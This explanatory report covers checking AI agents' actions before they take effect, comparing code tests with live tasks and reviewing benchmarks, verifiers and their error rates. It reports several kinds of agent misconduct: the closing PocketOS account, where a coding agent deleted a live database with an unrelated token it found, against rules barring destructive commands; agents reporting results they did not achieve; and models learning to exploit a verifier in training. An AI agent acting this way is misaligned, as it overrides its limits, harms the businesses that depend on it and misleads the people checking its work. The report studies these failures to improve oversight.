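# Verifying what an AI agent does before it cannot be undone

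## Why a test suite can check code but not a sent email

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions through software and reading the results. Some agents write and run code. Computer-use agents operate applications through the screen, by clicking and typing. Agents now fix bugs, send payments, edit customer records and answer mail, and they sometimes make mistakes. Verification means finding out whether an action is right. The verifier is the program, person or other model that checks the action.

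Long before AI agents existed, programmers learned to run a collection of tests after changing their code and to hold the change back until the tests passed. This method also works well for agents that write code. An agent that sends an email has no comparable safeguard. Once the recipient has read the message, a check can show that it was wrong, but little can be done about it. This is a problem even when nobody is attacking the system and every mistake is accidental, such as misreading an instruction or clicking the wrong button.

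### The agent's loop, and where a check can go

Every agent works in a loop of observing and acting. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a test environment for computer-use agents, describes this loop formally. At each step the computer is in some state, and the agent receives an observation of it. The observation is usually partial, since a screenshot shows one screen but not everything on the disk. The agent then takes an action, such as a click at a given pixel, which moves the computer into a new state and leads to the next observation. The loop runs until the agent declares the task done or impossible, or reaches a step limit (15 in the paper's experiments).

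In many turns of the loop, the agent only looks something up. These read-only actions, such as searching an inbox or opening a product page, change nothing. A write action changes something outside the agent, such as a file, an order or a message. The commit is the moment when a proposed action takes effect. An agent can spend ten minutes composing an email and rewrite it six times, but the commit happens only when it clicks Send.

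*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, distinguishes three points at which a verifier can check an agent's work. The verifier can examine the whole plan before the agent does anything, so a bad plan can be rejected before it has any effect. This requires a complete plan, and most of the plan-checking methods in the review also need a fixed workflow defined in advance. The verifier can also examine each action just before it runs. This works for an agent that plans as it goes, but the verifier cannot judge steps the agent has not yet produced. Both are pre-action checks, because they come before the commit. A post-hoc check examines the finished run, when the complete record is available for audits and training but it is too late to prevent harm.

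How much the timing matters depends on how the action goes wrong. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) fixes the correct effect of every action before anything runs, then sorts what happens into three outcomes. In a success, the effect matches the target. In a clean failure, the system refuses the action or the action has no effect, so the agent learns that it failed and can try again. In a silent failure, the action takes effect wrongly and raises no error. For example, a command with an option that the installed program does not support fails cleanly, because it produces an error message that the agent reads before correcting the command. An instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file fails silently if the file has since shifted by one line. It overwrites the wrong lines and reports success, so nothing prompts the agent to look again, and the damage may surface much later or not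 at all.

Papers label verifiers' mistakes inconsistently. Althoubi counts a valid command that the verifier rejects as a false positive, while Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, uses the term for a wrong outcome that the verifier accepts. This report uses plainer terms. A false pass is a wrong action or failed task that the verifier accepts. A false alarm is a correct action or successful task that it rejects. The catch rate is the share of wrong actions that the verifier stops.

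Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are wrong, and the verifier stops 40 of the wrong ones along with 19 good ones. Its catch rate is 80 percent, with 10 false passes and 19 false alarms. About 1 percent of the 941 actions that go ahead are wrong, which sounds much better than missing one error in five, though both figures describe the same verifier. Audits of test suites usually report the share of accepted work that is wrong, which can't substitute for the catch rate.

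### How a coding agent uses tests

A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a known input and compares the result with the one the programmer expects. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an audit of such tests, discusses a real task involving Django, a framework for building websites in Python. Django can open a command-line session on a PostgreSQL database. The task was to change Django so that it hands over the password in an environment variable (a named setting that one program passes to another).

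An agent given this job works in its own copy of Django's code. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a system that reviews coding agents while they work, divides such work into searching, viewing, editing, testing and submitting. The agent searches for the file that builds the database command, reads it, and edits it. Then it runs two kinds of tests. The first kind fails on the old code and should pass after the edit. One such test supplies the password "secret" and checks for "secret" in the variable. The second kind passed before the edit and should still pass, since a change to password handling should not break anything else.

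If a test fails, the agent gets a message with the test's name, the expected value and the actual value. It reads this, edits the code and reruns the tests, perhaps a dozen times. Each failed test is a clean failure in the sense above, and it does little harm because the broken versions exist only in the agent's copy, where no website depends on them. When the tests pass, the agent submits a patch, which is a file listing the lines to change. A maintainer can read the patch before merging it into the project, and release comes after that.

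Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this arrangement into *SWE-bench*, the field's standard benchmark for several years. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran each candidate's new tests with and without the human programmer's fix, and kept only the 2,294 tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing. In each task, a model receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the code before the fix, averaging some 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. The model's patch must make the failing tests pass. A median of 51 further tests per task check that whatever worked before still works.

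The model never sees the grading tests. During the task, an agent has only the project's existing tests and any it writes itself, and the hidden tests then determine whether the final patch passes. The official grading service runs every patch against a fixed snapshot inside a container, a sealed software environment, so the same patch should get the same result each time. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that one failed test of either kind is enough to fail the task. *SWE-bench* used both kinds of test to grade patches, but in ordinary development programmers also use them to check code as they work, and that is the use that matters to anyone who must let an agent act.

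The benchmark is now of little use for measuring progress. The best model of 2023 resolved 1.96 percent of the tasks. In 2024 OpenAI and a group of software engineers reviewed 1,699 of them and kept 500 as a cleaner set, SWE-bench Verified. The top score on that set had reached 80.9 percent by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the remaining failures came from faulty tests, and every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, evidently because it had seen them in training. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

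OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. It then audited that benchmark as well, estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Mei and colleagues use a corrected sample of SWE-Bench Pro alongside newer sets such as Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE. Although the benchmarks have changed, the basic design, a snapshot plus two kinds of tests, is still the clearest example of how machines check code.

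### What the tests depend on

The design looks so natural that it is easy to miss how much it takes for granted. Five conditions have to hold.

The agent needs a separate copy to work on, because if it edited the running website, its mistakes would already be affecting users when a test failed. It must be able to reset that copy so that the effects of one attempt don't interfere with the next. The same code must also give the same result on every run, or the agent can't tell whether its last edit caused a failure. Even tests of code sometimes don't meet this requirement. OpenAI found that some of the original SWE-bench tests could fail just because of the operating system or the version of Python. Finally, each run should take only a little computer time, because the agent has to fail many times in a row before it succeeds.

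The last condition is an expected result written down in advance. The Django test contains the word "secret" because a programmer knew, before any agent started, what the variable should hold. *SWE-bench* gets its expected results from people who had already solved the problem, and Althoubi gets them by constructing the target first. Without an expected result, a run produces only a record of what happened, and someone still has to decide whether it should have happened.

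### Ordering printer paper from a live shop

Now suppose a company gives a computer-use agent its account at an online shop and asks it to order two boxes of A4 printer paper for delivery to the office by Friday.

The agent begins by searching, which is read-only, so it can safely search as often as it likes. But stock, prices and the order of the results can differ from one visit to the next, and the site may be down. *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents* (2025), which evaluates agents on live websites, describes skipping tasks whose site is unreachable on the day. There is also no expected result to test against. The instruction asks for two boxes of paper without specifying the number of sheets, the weight or the maximum price, though the person who gave it would recognise a bad answer on sight.

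The agent picks a product and puts it in the cart. This is its first write action, and a mild one, because the cart is a staging area. Nothing ships from it, and the agent can take things out again. But the agent cannot reset the shop to its earlier state. Emptying the cart does not bring back this morning's price, or the last two boxes if another customer has bought them.

Next the agent fills in the delivery details. The account's saved address is the office the company left in March, but the form accepts it because it is a valid address. At this point, the agent or a second reader can still check the details by comparing the screen with what the customer wants. But they need to know the new address, which may not be written down anywhere.

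When the agent clicks "Place order", none of these conditions holds. There is no second copy of the shop in which to test the button, and clicking it again buys more paper, so each trial costs the price of the goods. If the page hangs after the click, the agent doesn't know whether it has placed the order. A coding agent can safely rerun a test that hangs, but a shopping agent that clicks again may order twice. Abrich notes that agents do repeat a write when they cannot tell whether the first attempt took effect. Here, the likely result is a duplicate order, bringing the total to four boxes.

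After placing an order, the agent should read the confirmation page, which shows an order number. But this check happens after the fact and confirms only that the shop received an order. The same page would appear if the agent had ordered the wrong paper and sent it to the old address. The customer may be able to cancel the order if someone notices in time. Firm evidence is also hard to get when evaluating agents on live websites. On its live-website benchmarks, *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents* uses a language model to judge whether the agent completed the task. For OSWorld, where the researchers control the machine, a script inspects the result.

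### Staged work and live work

The difference is not that code is inherently checkable by machine and office work is not.

Tests run after an agent edits code but before users get the change. From inside the repository they look like post-hoc checks, because they check an edit the agent has already made. But the edit only reaches users at release, which is a separate step, so relative to release the tests are pre-action checks. Checking after the edit is safe because programmers postpone its effect on users until the tests have run.

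The important distinction is therefore between staged work and live work. In staged work, nobody depends on the result until a person or a program releases it. A patch in a branch is staged, and so is an email in the drafts folder, which a colleague can read and correct as thoroughly as any code. In live work, the action affects others immediately. A coding agent that runs a command on the database customers are using is doing live work, however good its tests are, just as the shopping agent is when it clicks "Place order". For this reason, *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) scores such mistakes by what is still lost after the recovery procedure has run.

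Whether a task can be checked before it becomes irreversible can depend on how someone has set it up. Giving an agent a drafts folder instead of a Send button, or a copy of the data to rehearse on, lets people check its work first, even if the agent is no more capable.

### How benchmarks check computer use

Researchers check the results of computer-use agents automatically and publish success rates to the second decimal place. Their method confirms the point, because they first rebuild the missing conditions by hand.

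OSWorld contains 369 tasks in real applications such as a browser, a mail program and an office suite, all running inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within a real one. Each task begins by restoring a snapshot, a stored copy of the machine's complete state. Setup commands then download files and open windows to imitate a person in the middle of their work. When the agent finishes, one function retrieves the evidence, such as the saved spreadsheet or the browser's cookies, and another compares it with what the task's author expected. Xie and colleagues needed 134 comparison functions because there is no general test for whether the user got what they wanted. For tasks whose right answer changes from day to day, they wrote programs that fetch the current value from the web during grading. They also had to reverse engineer the mail program's encrypted account data.

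Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours over more than three months building and double-checking the set, or nearly five hours per task. The median task took a person just under two minutes to complete. A benchmark is worth that effort because hundreds of agents will attempt the same task. Someone who wants paper by Friday will not spend five hours writing a checker for an order they could place themselves in two minutes.

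When the benchmark appeared, the best model completed 12.24 percent of the tasks and people completed about 72 percent. According to Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, agents now complete more of the tasks than the human baseline. They also ran one strong agent, built on GPT-5, ten times on each task. It succeeded at least once on about 78 percent of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36 percent. In a virtual machine you can keep a successful run and discard the others, but in a live shop the effects of every run remain.

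Part of this unreliability comes from instructions that don't fully state the expected result. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to spell out what each checker would look for, without giving away the solution. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 45 to 58 percent for the GPT-5 agent and from 61 to 67 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before the rewrite, the agents had sometimes failed by doing something reasonable that the checker's author did not have in mind. Live users also leave expectations out of their instructions, and no checker shows when an agent has missed them.

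AppWorld simulates the applications that an agent uses. *ProST* (2025) describes the benchmark as having simplified versions of nine everyday services, including Amazon, Venmo and Gmail, and 750 tasks that an agent carries out by writing code. At the end of a task, a program checks the final state of the database against assertions that people wrote for that task. A test suite can therefore check a sent email if the mail service is simulated and there is no real recipient.

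AppWorld also requires a correct run to do what was asked and leave everything else alone. Program specifications express the first requirement as a postcondition, which states what must now be true, and the second as a frame condition, which states what must not have changed. One AppWorld task asks the agent to send Venmo payment requests to colleagues who still owe their share of a work dinner. The tests check which database tables changed, that the agent neither edited nor deleted existing requests, and that each new request matches the share its receiver owes.

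Abrich tested how well this holds up by deliberately damaging correct runs. AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 runs with missing work or a wrong value. Abrich then repeated the last write of the correct solution in each of 48 tasks. Thirty-three of these runs passed without adding any record to the database, so they had no confirmed error. The tests rejected nine. The remaining six were false passes, in which a colleague got a second request for the same dinner or the same song went into a queue twice. The tests matched requests by receiver but did not count them. With one added line per task template requiring the exact number of new records, the tests rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the correct runs.

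The six planted errors show which half of correctness the tests miss, but not how often agents make such mistakes, since the person who wrote them had read the tests first. WorkArena, a benchmark of office forms in a browser, has a similar gap for a more mechanical reason. It records unrequested changes in a flag stored in the web page, and the flag is lost when submitting the form loads a new page. When the verifier ran only after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which an unrequested field had been filled in.

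*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a stricter design. Whoever writes a task lists every change it may legitimately make, and a program compares the database before and after. Any change not on the list counts as unauthorized. If the writer forgets a legitimate change, the usual result is a false alarm, which is annoying but safer than missing a duplicate. The method requires reading the entire database twice, which a shop's customer cannot do because they see only what the shop displays.

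### Patches that pass and are still wrong

A serious objection to the argument so far is that tests often miss errors. A test covers the cases its author thought of, and an agent's patch can be wrong in all the others. If that happens a lot, the contrast between checkable code and uncheckable email seems to overstate how well tests can check code.

Wrong patches often pass a test suite. Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, all of which had passed the official tests. They added tests for relevant lines that the old ones never reached, then generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to expose them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, almost 20 percent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

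One example is a Django task in which a patch must put a password into an environment variable. The variable accepts only text, and the password might be stored as a number, so a correct patch converts it to text first. The original test tried only the password "secret", so twenty-five patches that left out the conversion passed.

Other audits give other figures, partly because they count different things. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses an earlier study of 877 passing patches from three systems. When the investigators ran all of the developers' own tests instead of the benchmark's selection, 68 patches failed, or about 8 percent. They also generated inputs to compare the patches with the human fixes, and 260 patches behaved differently. They examined 77 of these by hand and found that 22 were wrong and 4 were right, but they could not tell for the other 51.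 A patch can differ from the human fix and still be correct, so an audit that reports a large number of differing patches may overstate how many are wrong.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard in *SWE-Proof*. They wrote formal specifications, precise mathematical statements of what the code must do, for all 500 Verified tasks, and looked for inputs on which a patch violates them. They found such inputs for around a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 patches that passed the tests. So plausibly 8 to 25 percent of patches that pass are wrong, depending on the agent and on how thoroughly one checks.

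The tests look worse when measured by the share of errors they catch. In the audit by Yu and colleagues, the top agent's scores on 500 tasks correspond to 394 patches that passed the original tests and 311 that also passed the stronger ones. The original tests therefore accepted 83 wrong patches and rejected 106 others. If all 106 were wrong, the tests caught about 56 percent of that agent's errors. The true figure may well be lower, because tests also reject correct patches. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 Verified tasks that one of its models often failed, and they found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them, mostly tests that required a detail the task never mentioned, such as a function's name.

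Code that passes its tests may also still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass, after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. The study was fairly small, with four maintainers of three projects and 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR cautions that the agents had no chance to revise their patches in response to comments, as a human contributor would.

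This evidence should reduce anyone's confidence in a passing test run, but the distinction between staged and live work still holds. Every one of those faulty patches passed its tests in a copy before release, when somebody could still stop it. In METR's study, maintainers read code that had passed its tests and rejected it. Once a wrong email has been sent, no reviewer can stop it, and usually no test checked it beforehand.

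The audits show that the tests failed because the expected result was incomplete, even though copies, resets and easy reruns were all available. Ma and colleagues measured how much a complete expected result helps. When they gave the agent a correct formal specification to verify its work against, it resolved 95.1 percent of the tasks, up from 85.0 percent. When the agent had to write the specification itself, it did no better than with none, and only 56 percent of what it wrote passed an audit. The usual fault was a specification that covered only part of the required behaviour, like a test that checks who received a payment request but not how many requests were sent. An agent that orders paper starts with a one-line instruction, which leaves nearly everything unspecified.

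## Checking finished work, and when it comes too late

If nobody has written a checker for a task, a person can judge whether the agent completed it by reviewing a recording of the agent's actions and the screenshots it received. This is slow, because a run may contain dozens of screenshots and the mistake may be visible in only one. Developers therefore often have a language model judge the recording instead.

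WebVoyager, a benchmark of website tasks, includes a simple judge of this kind, a model that labels each run a success or failure based on the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge, from the web benchmark Online-Mind2Web, first extracts the key points of the task, then judges the run from the most relevant screenshots and the full list of actions. It does not use the agent's final answer, because agents sometimes report things they did not do. Both judges mark many failed runs as successes.

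### A rubric written before looking at the run

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a stricter system from Microsoft Research. It breaks the verdict into small questions and asks a language model each one separately.

A model first reads the task and writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. One task was to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The rubric gave points for identifying the product, finding it on Amazon, and taking the purchase as far as a "critical point" that the agent was not supposed to pass.

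The model writes the rubric from the task alone. In early versions, a single model call wrote the rubric and graded the run, and the criteria tended to fit whatever the agent had done. A model that hasn't seen the run can still write a bad rubric. When the task was to find a live music event on Eventbrite and the artists' songs on Spotify, an early rubric required ticket information and web links that nobody had asked for. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of the verifier's gain in agreement with people to better rubrics.

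A good rubric also avoids punishing one mistake twice. One agent had to list the members of two boy bands and find the net worth of the member with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick, which is one letter longer, and then looked up Timberlake's net worth. The verifier took off points for the wrong name but not for the lookup, which was reasonable given the name. Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, the verifier has to use the run to determine which criterion applies.

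A model then scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, and the verifier keeps the few best for each. In a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, this left ten distinct screenshots for close reading. The whole procedure took about 65 model calls. The verifier grades the rubric once from the agent's text alone and again with the screenshots, and a difference between the two grades can expose an invented claim. One agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2 percent, but the abstract the agent had opened gave 2.8 percent.

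The verifier then reports two scores. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

process score = points earned ÷ points available, counting only the criteria that apply

The outcome score is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but has no password for the login page can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. A customer cares mainly about the outcome, but a developer comparing agents will want both scores.

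A rubric cannot list everything that should not happen, so in a last pass the verifier searches the run for actions that the user did not request and that have real consequences. One agent, asked to compare two shops' delivery options for a coolant sensor, put the sensor in a shopping cart. Unlike AppWorld's tests, which can inspect a database, the Universal Verifier has to find such a change in a screenshot or in the list of actions.

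### How often the verdict is right

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a collection of runs that people had labelled for both process and outcome. All the runs came from Fara-7B, a small computer-use model. In-house experts labelled 140 of them, and annotators working through the company Browserbase labelled another 106. The table compares the verifiers' outcome verdicts with those labels, giving false passes as a share of failed runs and false alarms as a share of successful ones.

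| Verifier and underlying model | False passes, in-house set | False passes, Browserbase set | False alarms, in-house set | False alarms, Browserbase set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

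The paper's main results compare the Universal Verifier with other verifiers running on older models. Much of the gap between them closes when all use the same model. For example, WebVoyager's false-pass rate on the in-house set falls from 45 to 10 percent. But the upgraded verifiers then reject far more successful runs on that set, and they still accept more than a quarter of the failed runs on the Browserbase set. So the design does help, although the Universal Verifier rejects nearly a third of successful runs on both sets.

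A verifier with a low false-pass rate can still accept many failed runs when most runs fail. The published rates imply that only about one in six runs on the Browserbase set succeeded. The verifier would then have accepted about twelve good runs and seven bad ones, so more than a third of the accepted runs were failures. With a stronger agent, failures would make up a much smaller share of the runs the same verifier accepted. The counts are also small, since the 1 percent false-pass rate on the in-house set amounts to less than one run out of about 60 failures.

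Human judgment is also an imperfect standard, because people disagree with each other. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Universal Verifier scored 0.58 against the Browserbase labels, and two human annotators scored 0.53 to 0.57 against each other. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.

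That conclusion needs some care, because the annotators judged each run both before and after reading the verifier's reasoning. Their agreement with the verifier rose from 0.39 to 0.63, and of the 34 outcome judgments they changed, 31 went from success to failure. Some of this may be deference to the verifier, but the annotators' comments also describe real errors that they had missed. For example, one agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator passed the run, which looked methodical because the agent had set all the right filters, but then noticed with the help of the verifier's report that a cheaper car was still visible in the results.

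Verdicts on an agent's work are much more accurate when the correct answer has already been recorded. *ARE* (2025), Meta's platform for testing agents in simulated environments, includes a simulated phone for which annotators recorded the write actions that solve each task. Its verifier ignores the agent's read actions and compares its write actions with the recorded ones. Some details must match exactly, such as which email the agent answered, while a language model compares more flexible details, such as the wording of the reply. On 450 hand-labelled runs, the verifier's verdicts matched the human labels 98 percent of the time. A language model given all the actions and criteria in one prompt matched them 72 percent of the time, and nearly half of the runs it accepted were failures.

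The method works only if each task has a single correct set of write actions. If the annotator sent a message through one chat app and the agent uses another, the agent fails. Annotators can design test tasks to avoid this ambiguity.

### When the screen looks right and nothing was saved

A screenshot has a more basic weakness as evidence. When an agent changes a figure in a spreadsheet, the program normally changes a copy in memory and displays the new figure on the screen. The file on disk keeps the old figure until the agent saves. If the agent stops before saving, the last screenshot shows the correct figure, but the next person to open the file finds the old one. The screenshot can't reveal this unless the program displays a sign of unsaved changes.

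*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the verifier inspect the machine itself. The system, from Google and the University of Hong Kong, starts after the agent has finished. It first finds out which applications, folders and databases exist, and only then writes its rubric. That order helps with unfamiliar software. A user who asks an agent to save a note does not say where the application keeps its notes, so a verifier that guesses may look in the wrong folder and find nothing.

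VeriCUA then chooses a check for each requirement. It can take a fresh screenshot, read a file or query a database, but cannot write anything. After each result, it decides what to inspect next. It may use the agent's report that the task is complete as a guide to where to look, but the report alone cannot satisfy a requirement. One reading of stored data, such as a file's contents, is enough to confirm that the agent met a requirement, but VeriCUA needs two separate checks to rule that the agent missed it. If there isn't enough evidence for either ruling, the requirement's status stays unknown, and VeriCUA may give no verdict on the task.

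One Android agent was supposed to record one video but recorded three. It reported success, and two verifiers accepted the run. A third, VeriCUA, checked the phone's media store, found the extra recordings and rejected the run. The agent's error resembles the duplicate payment requests that AppWorld's tests missed.

Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with two simpler verifiers in three environments: AndroidWorld (phone applications), OSWorld, and ScienceBoard (scientific software). The first is a model that is given only the instruction and the last screenshot. The second writes a checking script for each task and runs it once.

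| Environment | VeriCUA: false passes | VeriCUA: cases left undecided | Last-screenshot judge: false passes | Generated script: false passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 7.7% | 18% | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| OSWorld | 13.9% | 22% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| ScienceBoard | 5.4% | 30% | 24.8% | 21.7% |

VeriCUA can leave a run undecided, while the competing methods gave a verdict on every run. Its scores count undecided runs as rejections, so they can never be false passes. This explains some of VeriCUA's advantage, but not all of it, since it was right on 89 to 95 percent of the runs it did decide. However, on ScienceBoard it rejected or left undecided 40 percent of the successful runs.

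The OSWorld figure probably makes VeriCUA look worse than it is. Sun and colleagues count about 18 of its 28 false passes there as successful runs that the benchmark's checker had marked as failures, which would leave about ten real false passes.

On AndroidWorld, letting VeriCUA read stored data as well as the screen raised the share of runs it could decide from 45 to 82 percent. The number of false passes stayed at three. A verifier that can answer "unknown" can avoid being misled by the screen, but with the screen alone, VeriCUA left more than half the runs undecided.

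This kind of checking depends on access to the system's records. In the AndroidWorld tests, VeriCUA had administrator rights over a simulated phone, so it could read any record that the benchmark's own checker could. A shop's customer can see only the confirmation page, which is the kind of evidence VeriCUA was designed to go beyond.

### Checking after each step

The verifiers described so far check a run only after it ends. This wastes effort on long tasks, because an agent that clicks the wrong window at step 5 carries the consequences into every later step. If each of 50 steps has a 1 percent chance of going wrong and the agent never repairs anything, it finishes without an error with probability 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61 percent. If a check after each step catches four errors in five, and the agent can redo the faulty step correctly, the chance of a lasting error falls to 0.2 percent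 per step, and about 90 percent of runs finish without one. Real errors are less independent than this calculation assumes, but checking each step still improves the odds.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, built such checks into an agent at Huawei. The agent names the target window whenever it clicks or types, and the software around it tries to bring that window to the front. If that fails, the software returns an error instead of sending input that might land unnoticed in the wrong document. If it succeeds, the agent gets a success mark and a new screenshot of the window 0.8 seconds later.

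The success mark means only that the input reached the window. The agent must still look at the picture to see whether the click had the intended effect. For saved work, it can also read the file back from disk to check the actual fonts or cell values. The software counts edits in each window since the last save and reminds the agent to save after six. It recognises only saves made with a keyboard shortcut, so an agent that saves through the menu may get an unnecessary reminder.

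The whole system completed 93.5 percent of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, while Anthropic's own agent completed 83.4 percent with the same underlying model. Step checks were only one of several differences between the two. When the researchers tested the system on 49 tasks with the new picture, the success mark and the window check switched off, it completed two fewer, which is within the normal variation between runs. Neither loss came from a missing check.

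The clearest benefit of the automatic screenshots was lower cost. Without them, the agent requested a view of the screen 195 times instead of 61 on tasks in the image editor GIMP, and the estimated cost rose by 57 percent. The agent still checked its work, but each check took an extra turn. The experiment therefore supports step checks as a cheaper way to verify work, but it doesn't show how many errors they prevent.

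A check that runs after step 30 is too late to prevent a mistake in that step, but it can still prevent one in step 31. If step 30 put a word in the wrong cell, that is good enough, because the agent can correct the cell before anyone sees it. If step 30 sent an email by mistake, the check can stop the agent from sending a second one, but the first can't be taken back.

### Where a late verdict is enough

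Post-hoc checks work well for evaluation because the agent acts inside a virtual machine, nobody depends on the result, and the goal is to learn about the agent. A false pass still inflates the score. On the WebVoyager benchmark, an agent built on GPT-5 had a success rate of 90.6 percent according to the benchmark's own judge and 71.0 percent according to the Universal Verifier. Part of that gap must come from the Universal Verifier marking successful runs as failures, so the true rate probably lies between the two.

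Training demands more of a verifier. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and its developers reward the attempts that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts unsaved spreadsheets, the model is rewarded for leaving them unsaved. *ARE* reports that models learned to exploit its verifier in this way, and adds a check on whether the agent's messages make general sense. It also helps if the verifier can decline to decide, because a developer with thousands of runs can discard the doubtful ones and train on the rest, which a customer with a single order can't do.

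Late checks also suit live work that the agent can repeat or reverse. If the agent searched for the wrong product, it can search again. If it put a meeting on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and nobody has looked at the calendar yet, it can move the meeting. The GoEX paper, which proposes a system for running agents' actions, argues more generally for judging results afterwards, provided that the actions can be undone or their damage limited.

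### Why accuracy does not make up for delay

Without that condition, the quality of the verdict stops mattering. Say that a harmful action leaves a window of time, *w*, in which somebody can still stop or reverse its effects. Finding the error takes time *d*, and responding takes time *r*. The check can prevent the harm only if

*d* + *r* < *w*

This condition does not depend on the verifier's accuracy. If *d* is one minute and *w* is zero, even a perfect verifier is too late to help restore the earlier state. Its findings can still prompt people to apologise or start repairs, and can help prevent the next mistake.

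The verifiers described above are slow for software. One VeriCUA pass takes about 100 seconds, and Sun and colleagues say it suits filtering and training better than interactive use. The Universal Verifier can't start until it has the full recording. People are usually slower still, because someone has to notice that something is wrong, work out what the agent did and find the person who can stop it.

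### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published a long account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The hosting company, Railway, gave its side a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by an employee, Abdelwahab. The two accounts agree on the basic sequence of events.

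On Friday 24 April the agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It found a mismatch in login details. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk that Railway attaches to a customer's service. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage internet domain names. The agent used it to send Railway a single command, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's ID.

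Railway's system carried out the command immediately, without requiring confirmation. Crane puts the time at nine seconds. The volume held the live database. The agent had been working in staging, but the token also gave it access outside staging.

Information about the command's effects was available before it ran. Railway's documentation for the command included the sentence "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." A Railway employee had quoted it to another customer less than two weeks earlier. That customer, antjanlaban, had used the same command on 13 April to remove one of two conflicting volumes and had picked the wrong one (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). The employee replied that a deletion made through Railway's web dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours, but one made with this command took effect immediately.

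Crane also quotes the documentation, according to which wiping a volume deletes its backups. The project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Only the token might have misled a careful reader. Crane says that when he created it, nothing warned him that it could delete a database.

Within ten minutes of the deletion, Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive. He also asked the agent for an explanation. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had neither checked whether other environments shared the volume nor read Railway's documentation. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what led to its action, but this one accurately detailed what was wrong with the action. It did not help recover the data.

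Crane noticed the deletion within ten minutes. That would have been soon enough to prevent any loss if the agent had used the dashboard, which allows 48 hours to cancel a deletion. The agent instead used a command that allowed no time to cancel, so noticing within one second would have made no difference.

Crane restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping those companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

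Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a message of 27 April in which Crane announced the recovery. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway both confirmed it. The accounts differ on much of the rest.

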